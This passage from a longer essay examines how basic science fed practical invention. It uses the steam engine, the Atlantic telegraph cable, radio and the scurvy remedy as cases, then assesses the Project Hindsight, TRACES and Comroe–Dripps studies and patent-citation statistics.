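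James Watt saw a larger waste in Newcomen's engine. The cylinder had to be hot to hold steam and cold to condense it, so each stroke used much of the steam to reheat the metal. Watt, who patented his engine in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. His friend Joseph Black had discovered latent heat, the heat a substance absorbs when it boils or melts without getting warmer. Watt later wrote that Black's theory had not suggested the invention, but that Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped him.

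In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, asked whether there was any limit to the work an engine could get from heat, and whether some other fluid might do better than steam. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine taking in heat at 100°C (373 K) and giving it up at 20°C (293 K) can convert at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. Newcomen's engines managed around 1 per cent at best. Carnot reached his result while believing that heat was an indestructible fluid, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the argument around 1850.

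Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* treats thermodynamics as the best example of knowledge flowing "uphill", from tinkering to universal law. That is fair for the theory of heat, but Carnot might have had no steam engine to study if a funder had stopped research on vacuums in 1640 because nobody could use a vacuum.

### The Atlantic cable

In the early 1850s telegraph operators noticed that a sharp signal sent into an undersea cable arrived late and spread out. Michael Faraday explained that the cable was storing charge. It was a copper wire in an insulating sleeve with seawater outside, and the wire had to fill with charge along its whole length before a steady current could flow. Wires strung on poles store very little charge, so operators on land had hardly seen the problem.

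Thomson, a young professor at Glasgow who later became Lord Kelvin, took up the question in 1854. Hunt (2004), in *Lord Cable*, recounts that he borrowed his equations from Joseph Fourier's theory of heat, because a signal spreads along a cable much as warmth spreads along an iron rod. If each kilometre of cable has resistance r and capacitance c (its capacity to store charge), the voltage V at distance x and time t obeys

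∂²V/∂x² = rc ∂V/∂t,

and the delay at the far end of a cable of length L is proportional to rcL². The square has a simple explanation. Doubling the length doubles the charge the cable must take in and also doubles the resistance the charge must pass through, so the delay is four times as long.

Thomson applied this to a 300-mile line under the Black Sea, which carried at most five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long, so it would have 6 × 6 = 36 times the delay, and each word would take about seven minutes. Making the whole cable six times as thick would restore the speed, because the resistance would fall 36-fold while the capacitance per mile stayed the same. But every mile would then need 36 times as much copper and insulation. Investors could follow this arithmetic without understanding the differential equation behind it.

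Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, answered in 1856 that the law of squares was "a fiction of the schools". Hunt's longer account, *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, reports that Whitehouse measured delays of 0.08 seconds through 83 miles of wire, 0.79 seconds through 498 miles and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles. The delay grew about tenfold when the length grew sixfold from 83 to 498 miles, well short of the 36-fold increase the law predicted. It did not quite double when the length roughly doubled to 1,020 miles.

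These were real measurements, and Thomson at first could not say why they disagreed with him. After studying them he replied that the law held only if the sender applied the same kind of signal and the receiver judged its arrival in the same way. Whitehouse's batteries ran down and his receiving coils had delays of their own. (A sluggish receiver adds the same delay to a short cable as to a long one, so it makes the growth look gentler than it is.)

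Whitehouse had also sent current through three separately insulated wires at once and concluded that a thicker conductor would not help. But three wires together have a third of the resistance and three times the capacitance of one, so the product of the two is unchanged. Thickening a single wire lowers its resistance much more than it raises its capacitance.

Thomson had made a mistake too. The Black Sea line was slow mainly because its operators used poorly chosen and badly adjusted instruments, and he now calculated that it should have carried about 100 words a minute. He revised his estimate for an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness to 17 letters a minute, enough to make money. Both men eventually supported the project, and Thomson joined the company's board.

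The promoters had promised to have the cable working within ten months. A committee of three, none of them a cable engineer, took ten days to recommend a thin conductor. Whitehouse had asked for slightly thicker insulation and three more months for testing, though he often gets the blame for the design. Faraday, the leading electrical authority of the day, then delighted the company by wrongly telling a meeting of engineers that a thicker wire would delay signals more.

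Ships finished laying the cable on 5 August 1858, after several failed attempts. Whitehouse's receivers barely worked. The first readable words from Newfoundland, "Repeat, please", came through on Thomson's mirror galvanometer, which detects faint currents by bouncing a beam of light off a moving mirror. Whitehouse drove the cable with induction coils five feet long that produced thousands of volts. The board dismissed him on 17 August, officially for insubordination. The cable had stopped working by early September.

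The cable failed because its insulation broke down, a problem outside the law of squares, which is about signalling speed. Popular versions of the story instead have a practical man destroying the cable by ignoring the theory. Workers had left part of the cable in the sun, which melted some of the insulation, and had stored it in open sheds over the winter. Whitehouse's staff had repeatedly cut and spliced it for tests, and a storm had kinked it. His high voltages probably made existing faults worse, though Thomson's tests located the fatal fault hundreds of miles out to sea. A better grasp of theory would have led the company to use a thicker, faster cable and operate it more gently, but it would not have made the company store the cable carefully.

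Measurement may have mattered more than the law. In 1857 Thomson found that some commercial copper conducted nearly twice as well as other copper sold as equally pure. He persuaded the board to specify conductivity in its order for replacement cable, the first such clause in a cable contract. After 1858 he pressed for common electrical units, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee that produced essentially today's ohms, amps and volts. In 1865 the company began laying a thicker cable, but it snapped two-thirds of the way across. In 1866 the company landed a new cable, then recovered and completed the broken one.

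The work took twelve years from Thomson's analysis, and a commercial problem drove nearly all of it. But the equation came from Fourier's theory of heat, published in 1822, before telegraph cables were in use.

### Radio

In 1865, Maxwell calculated how fast an electromagnetic disturbance should travel through empty space, found that the result nearly matched the measured speed of light, and concluded that light was such a disturbance. His theory also allowed for waves much longer than those of light, which nobody had knowingly produced.

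Flexner stressed that Maxwell was not trying to build a radio, but Maxwell's work did have ties to industry. He joined the British Association's committee on electrical units in 1862 and helped measure its standard of resistance, which cable engineers badly wanted. In his theory, the speed of electromagnetic waves equals a ratio between two systems of electrical units, so measuring the units carefully helped test the theory.

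Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves between 1886 and 1888. He made a spark jump between two metal rods, which set current surging back and forth at a very high frequency. Across the room he placed a loop of wire with a tiny gap, and when the waves reached it, a faint spark crossed the gap. He then reflected the waves off a metal sheet so that they overlapped with the outgoing ones, and moved the loop to find where its sparks were strongest and weakest. He worked out the wavelength from the spacing and multiplied it by the calculated frequency, which gave a speed comparable to that of light. Hertz had no practical use in mind. He chose the topic partly because his teacher Hermann von Helmholtz had drawn his attention years earlier to a prize question on Maxwell's theory.

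Guglielmo Marconi began experimenting at his family's house near Bologna in the mid-1890s, when he was about 20. He used a spark transmitter and a detector that both derived from physicists' laboratory work. He modified the apparatus by trial and error, connecting one side to the ground and the other to a raised wire, and found that a higher wire gave a longer range. By 1896 he could signal over a couple of kilometres, including to a receiver behind a hill, and he took the system to Britain to find customers.

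On 12 December 1901, in Newfoundland, Marconi listened for the three dots of the letter S, sent from Cornwall some 3,500 km away, and reported hearing them. Given the physics of the day, he had little reason to expect the signal to reach him. Radio waves, like light, travel in nearly straight lines, and a straight line between the two places passes more than 200 km below the surface of the Atlantic. Waves do bend a little around obstacles, but mathematicians who calculated this bending around a globe found it far too weak to carry the signal that far.

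Only Marconi and an assistant heard the signal, and some engineers still doubt that they did, because radio waves of the likely wavelength fade badly in daylight. The doubt matters less because two months later, on a westbound liner, Marconi's equipment recorded messages on paper tape from about 2,500 km away. The range was much longer at night than by day, which nobody had predicted.

In 1902 Arthur Kennelly in the United States and Oliver Heaviside in Britain separately suggested that a layer of electrically conducting air high above the ground was turning the waves back. Edward Appleton and Miles Barnett found direct evidence for such a layer in 1924. Theory had come first and given experimenters something to look for, but practice then got ahead of it. Physicists learned about the upper atmosphere because a businessman had tried something that, in theory, should not have worked.

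### Scurvy

Scurvy killed more sailors than battle did on many long voyages. After months on salt meat and biscuit, gums swelled, old wounds reopened and men died. The cause is a lack of vitamin C, which humans need to make connective tissue but cannot produce themselves. Sailors found the cure by chance long before anyone knew this. *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases* quotes the record of Vasco da Gama's voyage, whose sick crew recovered six days after buying oranges in April 1498.

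James Lind, surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, compared six remedies for scurvy in 1747. He chose 12 men whose cases were as alike as he could find, gave them the same basic diet and treated them in pairs. Each pair received cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spiced paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The pair given citrus recovered within about a week. According to *An inflection point in global public health*, they then helped nurse the others because the fruit had run out.

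Nothing in Lind's description of the trial suggests that he assigned treatments by lot, although historians of medicine often call it the first randomised trial. The trial was still stronger evidence than its size suggests. If two of the 12 men had been about to recover whatever they took, the chance that both would be in the pair given citrus was 1 in 66.

The navy did not make lemon juice a general issue until 1795. Lind was partly responsible for the delay. His 1753 treatise listed many causes of scurvy, including damp air, and recommended preserving juice by heating it to a syrup, which destroys much of the vitamin. James Cook's crews stayed healthy on sauerkraut, malt and fresh food all at once, so nobody could tell which had helped. In *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, the naval surgeon Gillespie thought little of malt essence and "stinking" sauerkraut. He wanted preserved citrus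 juice, and reported that a Dutch ship captured in 1782 had carried more than 1,200 gallons of it.

Scurvy nearly disappeared from the fleet once it had a regular lemon ration. The navy knew that lemon juice worked but not why, and many people credited the acid. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, Trotter announced in 1800 that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, which he rated as highly as the freshest fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so his patients probably recovered because of something else they were eating.

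On the theory that acid cured scurvy, limes should have worked as well as lemons, and from the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemon juice with lime juice from British colonies in the West Indies. Researchers at the Lister Institute in London found in 1918 that fresh lime juice protected animals about a quarter as well as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was close to useless. About 10 mg of vitamin C a day prevents scurvy. The old ration of three quarters of an ounce of lemon juice supplied perhaps 8 to 10 mg when fresh, and the rest of the diet usually added a little. At a quarter of the strength, the same ration of lime juice would have supplied roughly 2 or 3 mg, before any losses to heat, air and copper pipes.

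For years hardly anyone noticed that lime juice did little to prevent scurvy, because steamships had shortened voyages and crews reached fresh food before they fell ill. Then the British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 had a severe outbreak. The official inquiry blamed its commander for sending out sledge parties without lime juice, though it would have done them little good.

Confidence in the old remedy weakened. Lincecum's *Salisylic Acid as an Anti-Scorbutic* (1879) recommended a chemical relative of aspirin based on seven cases. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an editorial in a medical journal, described the value of vegetables and lime juice as an "article of medical faith". By then, some doctors had turned to the theory that scurvy was poisoning from badly preserved meat.

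Researchers came to understand scurvy partly by luck. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were studying another disease when they produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which are among the few animals that cannot make vitamin C. Rats make their own, so they would not have developed scurvy. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated the vitamin in the late 1920s while studying how cells use oxygen, without knowing at first what it was.

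Craft knowledge is reliable in the conditions where people learned it. A ship's surgeon in 1800 knew that juice from a particular fruit, kept in a particular way, prevented scurvy, but he could not tell which of those details mattered. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* attributes the long dispute over the remedy to the lack of an explanation, since nobody could say why boiling or touching copper ruined the juice.

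More testing would also have helped. A surgeon who had repeated Lind's trial in 1865 with lemons and limes could have caught the error without knowing what a vitamin was. The navy thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and it would have been safer with no explanation at all. William Bourne went wrong in much the same way with his partly correct theory of lenses.

### What case histories cannot show

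These four cases are famous because they produced results. According to Cohen's survey of the 1600s, researchers also tried to use the new science to regulate rivers, restore hearing to the deaf and make fertiliser from wood juice, and nearly all of these efforts failed. Few people outside the history of science have heard of them, so they rarely come up in arguments about funding. A failure tends to be well documented only if somebody lost money publicly, as with the 1858 telegraph cable, whose investors and official inquiry produced hundreds of pages of testimony.

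Even an honest collection of successes can mislead. In an invented example, 100 open-ended projects produce five great successes and 1,000 practical projects produce 20. A book of great successes would contain four practical stories for every open-ended one, although each open-ended project was two and a half times as likely to succeed. A funder can't see that difference from case histories, because they don't include the number of attempts.

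They don't supply a starting date either. The table gives two defensible ones for each case.

| Practical result | Earlier start | Time lag | Later start | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Torricelli's vacuum, 1643 | 69 years | Papin's design, 1690 | 22 years |
| Working Atlantic cables, 1866 | Fourier's theory of heat, 1822 | 44 years | Thomson's analysis, 1854 | 12 years |
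| Marconi's Atlantic signal, 1901 | Maxwell's theory, 1865 | 36 years | Hertz's waves, 1888 | 13 years |
| The navy's lemon juice, 1795 | Da Gama's oranges, 1498 | 297 years | Lind's trial, 1747 | 48 years |

The history itself doesn't determine where an account should begin. Starting at the earlier date usually makes open-ended science look essential but slow, while starting at the later one makes the invention look like a prompt answer to somebody's problem.

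### Whether someone else would have done it

The hardest thing to learn from a case is what would have happened without the research. Simultaneous discovery, when two or more people independently find the same thing at about the same time, offers some evidence because it suggests that the discovery didn't depend on any one of them.

All four cases contain examples of more than one person reaching, or nearly reaching, the same result. Forrester quotes the historian Burstall's judgement that if Newcomen had not built his steam engine, somebody else would soon have built one like it, since Papin had very nearly done so. Thomson worked out for himself a method of comparing electrical resistances that Samuel Hunter Christie had devised in 1833 and Charles Wheatstone had described in 1843. In 1932 Charles Glen King in Pittsburgh and Szent-Györgyi in Hungary identified vitamin C within weeks of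 each other and argued about the credit.

In the case of radio, Flexner considered only whether Marconi was replaceable, but Maxwell and Hertz look more replaceable than his argument allows. Oliver Lodge was detecting electromagnetic waves along wires in Liverpool in 1888, when Hertz's results reached him. David Hughes, an inventor with a background in telegraphy, had picked up signals from sparks at several hundred metres in 1879, but visitors from the Royal Society persuaded him that he was seeing ordinary induction, and he didn't publish. The Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz put forward his own electrical theory of light in 1867, two years after Maxwell.

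Simultaneous discovery counts against the claim that a particular scientist or grant was essential, but it is much weaker evidence about whether society could have done without the whole line of research. Lodge was working from Maxwell's theory, and Papin and Newcomen both depended on Torricelli's vacuum, whether or not Newcomen knew it. Kennelly and Heaviside had the same idea in the same year because both were trying to explain Marconi's signals, and without those signals they would have had little to explain.

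Recorded rivals are also a biased sample, because a second person may abandon the work after reading that somebody else has finished. The discovery then appears in the record as a single one, just like a discovery that only one person was ever going to make.

Even when someone else would certainly have made the same invention later, the date still mattered. If another inventor would have built Newcomen's engine five years later, Newcomen deserves credit for five years of drained mines, but not for everything steam power did afterwards. Those five years might matter a great deal. Over nearly three centuries, many people discovered that citrus cures scurvy, while sailors kept dying of it.

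## Studies that traced finished inventions back to their sources

In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to settle the argument over basic and practical research by counting. Investigators took a finished product, listed the pieces of research behind it, classified each as basic or practical, and added them up. This improved on telling stories about famous inventions, because the investigators had to account for the dull components as well as the exciting ones. But they still had to decide how far back to look and how much each piece of research should count, and those decisions largely determined the answers.

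### Project Hindsight

Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) recall in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* that Congress had been asking what the Defense Department got for its research spending. Partly in response, the department set up Project Hindsight. Teams made up mostly of the department's own scientists and engineers took 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft, and compared each with the older equipment it replaced. When they found a component that depended on new knowledge, they asked the engineer who had used that knowledge where it came from. They then went to the person or document the engineer named, and traced the knowledge back in this way until they reached whoever had the idea first. They allowed about three months for each system.

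The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), counts "events". An event is "the occurrence of a novel idea and the subsequent scientific and engineering activity" in which people examine or test the idea, and it ends when they have shown that the idea is feasible. For example, demonstrating that a new kind of gyroscope could work was an event, but developing a prototype was not part of that event.

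The teams described 710 events, using data collected up to 1967. They classified 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent, or about 64, as science. Nearly all the scientists had also been working on a problem that somebody wanted solved. About 0.3 per cent of the events, or roughly two, came from undirected science.

These figures seem to count strongly against Flexner's view that the useful discoveries come from people who aren't trying to be useful, but they cover only a limited period. The teams traced new technology back only to about 1945, or to the development of the older equipment if that was later. They went further back for science, accepting some events from as early as 1935, but treated anything older as background.

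The cut-off matters because scientific results could take decades to be used in a weapon. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project and wrote the Hindsight report, found a median of nine years between a result in directed basic research (done to solve an assigned problem) and its use in a design. Some undirected work took 20 years or more. Engineers began developing many of the weapons in the second half of the 1950s. The teams would not have counted a discovery made in 1931 that became useful 25 years later in a missile begun in 1956.

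Old science was also hard to trace. Before the main project, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little carried out a pilot study of six weapon systems. Its report, *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues, 1965), explains that basic knowledge had often reached the textbooks by the time an engineer used it. The engineer usually did not know who had discovered it, so the interviewers had nobody to visit next.

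The preface to Isenson's report states that the study "did not examine the role of basic science", and he wrote that undirected research had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more. He thought that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events. He also noted that about 92 per cent of the contributors whose backgrounds he knew had degrees in science or engineering. This supports Bush's argument that basic research is worth paying for because it trains people, a benefit that a count of events leaves out.

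The line between science and technology was debatable too. The teams classified the development of a new material as technology, along with any measurements of a material's behavior that an engineer needed for a design. Some of that work might have counted as basic research in a university. The work they classified as science often explained something engineers were already doing. Torpedo propellers were noisy, for example, so scientists studied cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and their theory helped engineers design quieter propellers. Stokes would have grouped this with Pasteur's work on wine.

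Isenson found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something. One was the transistor and related solid-state devices, and the other was the thermal battery.

### TRACES and the choice of a starting date

The National Science Foundation, which mostly funded the kind of research that had done badly in Hindsight, paid for a study of its own. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. The investigators examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in electronics), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in frozen gas).

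TRACES identified 341 events and looked back much further than the Hindsight teams. About 70 per cent of the events were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without regard to an application, 20 per cent were mission-oriented research, and 10 per cent were development. Non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before an innovation, and about 90 per cent of it was complete ten years before it.

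So the peak in TRACES fell mostly in years that Hindsight hardly covered. To see how much this matters, suppose that a heat-detecting camera goes on sale in 2000, after a chain of ten events. Physicists studying crystals out of curiosity contributed seven of them, in 1943, 1949, 1955, 1961, 1968, 1974 and 1983. Engineers contributed the other three by growing the crystal in large sheets in 1988, building a small cooler in 1993 and assembling the camera in 1998.

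| How far back the investigator looks | Basic events | Practical events | Basic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (from 1980) | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 60 years (from 1940) | 7 | 3 | 70% |

Both rows cover the same history, but an investigator who looks back 20 years concludes that engineers with a practical goal did most of the work, while one who looks back 60 years concludes that most of it came from curiosity-driven research. Looking back further might change the answer again. The camera needs lenses, so an investigator who went back to the 1200s would have to include spectacle makers, who had a practical aim.

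The two studies differed in more than the length of the window. Two of the five innovations in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are mainly laboratory tools, which unsurprisingly depend heavily on science. The Hindsight teams also asked only what had made a weapon better than the one before it, while the TRACES investigators looked for everything important that had led to an innovation. A new cargo plane relies on the same laws of aerodynamics as the old one, so those laws help explain why it flies but not why it is better.

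Lyons and his co-authors also had to decide how far back to look when they repeated the Hindsight exercise for four Army systems: the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They listed 134 events, most of them late in development. They write that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory and found important events all along the way, but they chose not to because they were interested in what had improved on the previous tank. They still concluded that basic science had supplied the foundations of the systems, usually well before the weapons programmes began, whereas Isenson thought it had mostly explained things to engineers.

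The right starting date depends on the decision. A manager who needs a better torpedo in eight years can reasonably ignore physics from the 1920s, because it is already in textbooks and free to use. A government deciding whether to fund physics at all can't ignore it, because somebody had to do that work before it could reach the textbooks. Hindsight is therefore decent evidence for the manager's decision but poor evidence for the government's. TRACES bears on the government's decision, but it isn't strong evidence either, because it covered only five innovations, chosen by investigators working for an agency that funded basic science.

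Both sponsors got results that suited them. The Defense Department learned that research directed at its problems worked well and that it had directly paid for 85 per cent of the events, while the National Science Foundation learned that undirected research came first. These results could arise without dishonesty, because the sponsors had different responsibilities and so asked different questions, each of which assumed a different starting point.

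Lyons and colleagues remark that the original Hindsight study looks like a justification of the department's way of doing research. Their own first recommendation was that the Army should maintain strong laboratories of its own. (Lyons had directed the Army Research Laboratory, and Chait had been the Army's director of research and laboratory management.)

### Why the transistor counted as much as a capacitor

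The Hindsight teams gave every event the same weight. The transistor, which changed all of electronics, counted no more than an improved capacitor, a small component that stores charge. Isenson defended this rule in his report, arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. The computer needs all of these parts to be good, so he treated each advance as equally valuable.

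This defence is flawed because research can be necessary to an invention and still be easy to replace. The computer needs small capacitors, but if one laboratory had failed to make them, another probably would have succeeded, because everyone who built electronics with transistors wanted them. It is harder to say who else would have invented the transistor, or when. To weight a piece of research fairly, the teams would have had to estimate how much later the advance would have come without it, and they did not try to do this.

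By the report's own account, engineers developed small tantalum capacitors and better coils because they saw that the transistor's small size was wasted if the components around it stayed bulky. The transistor therefore prompted some of the technology events that outnumbered it. This makes the problem worse, because under this rule a discovery's share of the count shrinks as it leads to more useful work.

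Isenson partly conceded the point. He wrote that equal weights made sense only within a single weapon system, and that an event used in many systems must be worth more than an event used in one. But he thought a sample of 20 systems was too small to estimate how much more.

The share credited to science depends heavily on how much weight each event gets, and nobody knows the right weights. Suppose that one of the 64 science events was worth 100 ordinary ones. With the other 63, science would then count for 163 out of a total of 809, and its share would rise from 9 to about 20 per cent. If that event was worth 1,000 ordinary ones, the share would be 62 per cent.

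The pilot study provides a little evidence that the largest advances were more likely than the rest to come from research. Bastress and colleagues identified 87 events and classified 11 of them, about 13 per cent, as research and the others as development. They considered only two of the several hundred ideas they examined to be major breakthroughs. These were the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube, a device for studying very hot, fast-moving gas, and both were research. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if research had heavy-tailed returns.

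The consultants drew nearly the opposite lesson. They thought managers paid too much attention to breakthroughs and too little to modest innovations that reinforce each other. For example, the new torpedo's guidance system could search quickly, but this was useful only because the torpedo was fast. Its speed depended on a better fuel and motor, which required a new propeller, less noise from the water and better signal processing. None of these was a breakthrough, but together they made a vastly better torpedo. This is a good argument for funding modest work, and it is consistent with the idea that a few discoveries matter much more than the others.

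### Key articles in medicine

The most influential study of this kind in medicine was *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science*, published in *Science* in 1976 by Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist. They wanted to replace anecdotes about useful discoveries with data. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Then, with the help of specialists, they went through thousands of papers and identified 529 "key articles" that had been essential to those advances.

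They classified 62 per cent of the key articles as basic research and 41 per cent as not clinically oriented, meaning that the researchers had shown no interest in a medical problem when they did the work. Even if every article without a clinical aim was basic, at least 21 per cent of the key articles (62 minus 41) must have been both basic and clinically oriented. The 62 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the research came from scientists following their curiosity, though advocates of basic research often quote it as if it did.

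The overlap arises because Comroe and Dripps counted a study as basic if the researchers tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if they were studying sick patients in order to treat them. That definition is sensible, and much the same as the one Stokes later used for Pasteur, but it means that the 62 per cent includes a good deal of use-inspired work. The 41 per cent is closer to a measure of research with no medical use in view, and it is still a large share.

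Richard Smith criticised the study in a 1987 *British Medical Journal* article, *Comroe and Dripps revisited*. He objected mainly to the method, which relied on judgement at every important step. Someone had to decide which articles were "key" and which of those were basic. A reader who doubted the result had no good way to check it, and Comroe and Dripps were hardly neutral about the value of basic research.

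In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues reported trying to repeat the exercise for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the original method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. When they used citations to trace the research behind advances in this care, they estimated that between 2 and 21 per cent of it was basic, far below the original 62 per cent.

The new number should not replace the old one. Grant and colleagues concluded that the 1976 study was not good enough evidence for spending more on basic research, but they did not show that basic research contributes little. Their figures also come from one field of medicine and a different way of counting. Like the Hindsight interviews, citation trails can miss knowledge learned from textbooks, because doctors rarely cite its source.

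The Hindsight count was easier to repeat. As a check, two separate teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo. One team found almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 per cent of the other team's events. Both lists broke down in nearly the same way by cost, source of funding and type of laboratory. This agreement suggests that the teams were careful, but both followed the same rules and would have missed the same early science.

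### Time lags

People often cite the time lags in these studies to argue that funders should be patient, or that they needn't be, but the figures are easy to misuse because they measure different things. The nine years in Hindsight run from a scientific result to its use in a weapon's design. TRACES also reported an average of nine years, but measured from the first conception of an innovation to its demonstration, by which time most of the science behind it was already old. The 20 to 30 years in TRACES describe when non-mission research was most common, and individual lags were both shorter and longer.

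A short window also makes lags look shorter than they are. If the true lags were spread evenly between 5 and 45 years, the average would be 25, but an investigator who looked back only 25 years would miss half of the research and find an average lag of 15 years for the rest. The Hindsight figures may well have this bias, especially for undirected science, where Isenson had very few events. Directed research probably reaches products sooner, since somebody is waiting for the result, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

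### From counts to budgets

Isenson suggested one way to use his count to set a budget. Science had produced 9 per cent of the events, and a typical science event cost about $60,000, compared with about $45,000 for a typical technology event. The Hindsight report said one possible conclusion was that spending on mathematics and the physical sciences should be about a tenth of spending on weapons technology. Isenson limited this to a funder whose only aim was knowledge for weapons, and warned against applying it directly to the department's actual budget.

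Even with those limits, a funder can't work out a budget from these counts. They show where past successes came from, but the funder needs to know what another million dollars would produce. Like collections of case histories, these studies leave out the attempts that led nowhere. Bastress and colleagues traced some research forwards in time, but they included it only after checking that it had contributed to a weapon in use. They state that they gathered no sample of failed or unused projects for comparison.

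Isenson replied to this criticism in advance by pointing out that failure is hard to define. His best example was NAVAHO, an Air Force missile that never entered service. Its designers needed guidance systems and engines that did not yet exist, and the Air Force gave them demanding goals with plenty of freedom in how to reach them. Long-range ballistic missiles then made NAVAHO unnecessary. But the Hindsight teams repeatedly traced technology in later missiles, aircraft and nuclear submarines back to NAVAHO, where engineers had done early work on inertial navigation, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuelled rocket engines.

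NAVAHO had a practical aim throughout, and it succeeded as research even though it failed as a weapon. But the example does not resolve the complaint about missing failures, because the teams found NAVAHO by working backwards from weapons that succeeded. They would not have found a cancelled missile that contributed nothing to later ones. A fairer test would choose a sample of research projects before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow all of them forwards.

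## Statistics on papers, patents and grants

Patents and grants leave records that let economists follow research forwards, including research that led nowhere. Inventors who apply for a patent must list earlier work relevant to their invention, which may include scientific papers, and papers usually name the grants that paid for them. Economists can use these records to trace millions of papers by computer, whereas the Hindsight and TRACES teams worked through a few hundred events by hand. In a few cases, economists can also use the records to estimate what would have happened if a funder had spent less.

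### How far papers are from patents

Jones and Ahmadpoor (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million journal articles and counted the citations separating each paper from the nearest patent. Suppose a patent for a memory chip cites a paper on storing data reliably. That paper is at distance 1. It cites an older paper on error-correcting codes, which no patent cites, so the older paper is at distance 2. The paper on codes cites a paper in pure algebra, which is at distance 3. The study also counted the citations separating each patent from the nearest paper. The chip patent is at distance 1 because it cites a paper. A camera patent that cites the chip patent but no papers is at distance 2, and a tripod patent that cites only the camera patent is at distance 3.

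Of the articles with at least one citation, 80 per cent were linked through citations to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents were linked back to an article. These links were usually two to four citations long. Ramberg (2017), in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*, reports that patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were the most likely to cite papers, while patents on things like locks and envelopes were the least likely. Patents rarely cited mathematics directly, but many mathematical papers were linked to patents through other papers. On average, about six years passed between a paper and a patent application that cited it directly. Indirect links usually spanned less than 20 years.

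The 80 per cent figure supports Flexner less than it seems to, because long chains of citations form easily. In a hypothetical network, ten later papers cite each paper, and patents cite one paper in 100, picked at random. A paper then has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 chances of a link within three steps. The probability of at least one link is 1 − 0.99¹¹¹, or about 67 per cent. A fourth step adds another 1,000 papers and makes a link almost certain. Real citations cluster within subjects, so real chains reach fewer papers than this. Still, most papers could connect to a patent even if inventors had chosen their citations at random. The 80 per cent figure also leaves out articles that nobody ever cited.

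The results for patents that directly cite papers, and for the papers they cite, are more informative. Patents that cited a paper were 52 per cent more likely than other patents to become highly cited. Papers cited by a patent were four times as likely as other papers to be among the most cited in their field. Jones compares the scientists who write such papers to Pasteur, and the pattern counts against Flexner's worry that usefulness hinders great discoveries.

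However, a citation shows that somebody used a paper, not why somebody wrote it. In one of Ramberg's examples, scientists studied a heat-loving microbe from Yellowstone out of curiosity, and it later supplied a protein for cloning genes. This measure doesn't distinguish those scientists from Pasteur, who also had practical aims. Fame may also explain part of the pattern, since inventors are more likely to have heard of a famous paper.

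Jones and Ahmadpoor think their network partly supports the linear model too. Universities and other non-profit institutions produced nearly 80 per cent of the papers that patents cited directly, while companies owned most of the citing patents.

### Whether science makes a patent more valuable

Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2024), in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, applied the same distance measure to 1.2 million US patents that listed companies received between 1980 and 2010. They estimated each patent's value from how the company's share price moved around the day the patent office granted it. Companies often receive several patents on the same day, and nobody can tell which one moved the price, so the economists tried several ways of dividing the gain among the patents.

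Within the same company, patents that cited a paper were worth between 5.0 and 18.3 per cent more than patents that did not. The median across 24 versions of the calculation was 10.7 per cent. Patents two or three steps from science fell between those that cited science directly and those four steps away.

Two examples illustrate what "close to science" means. Coca-Cola patented a vending machine that cools drinks with a water mist, and the patent is five steps from any paper. McKesson patented a rotating storage system for medical supplies, which looks rather similar in the drawings. Its patent has a distance of 1 because it cites 15 scientific articles, including evidence that similar database systems had helped hospitals run better. A patent can therefore be at distance 1 while depending on science much less than Marconi's work depended on Maxwell's.

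Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions*, criticised the usual way of valuing patents from share prices for assuming that all the patents a company receives in a year come from one distribution of values. If science-based patents are worth more, the method underestimates their value and overestimates that of the rest. When the economists used a separate distribution for each kind, science-based patents were consistently more valuable, and by a wider margin than the old method had suggested.

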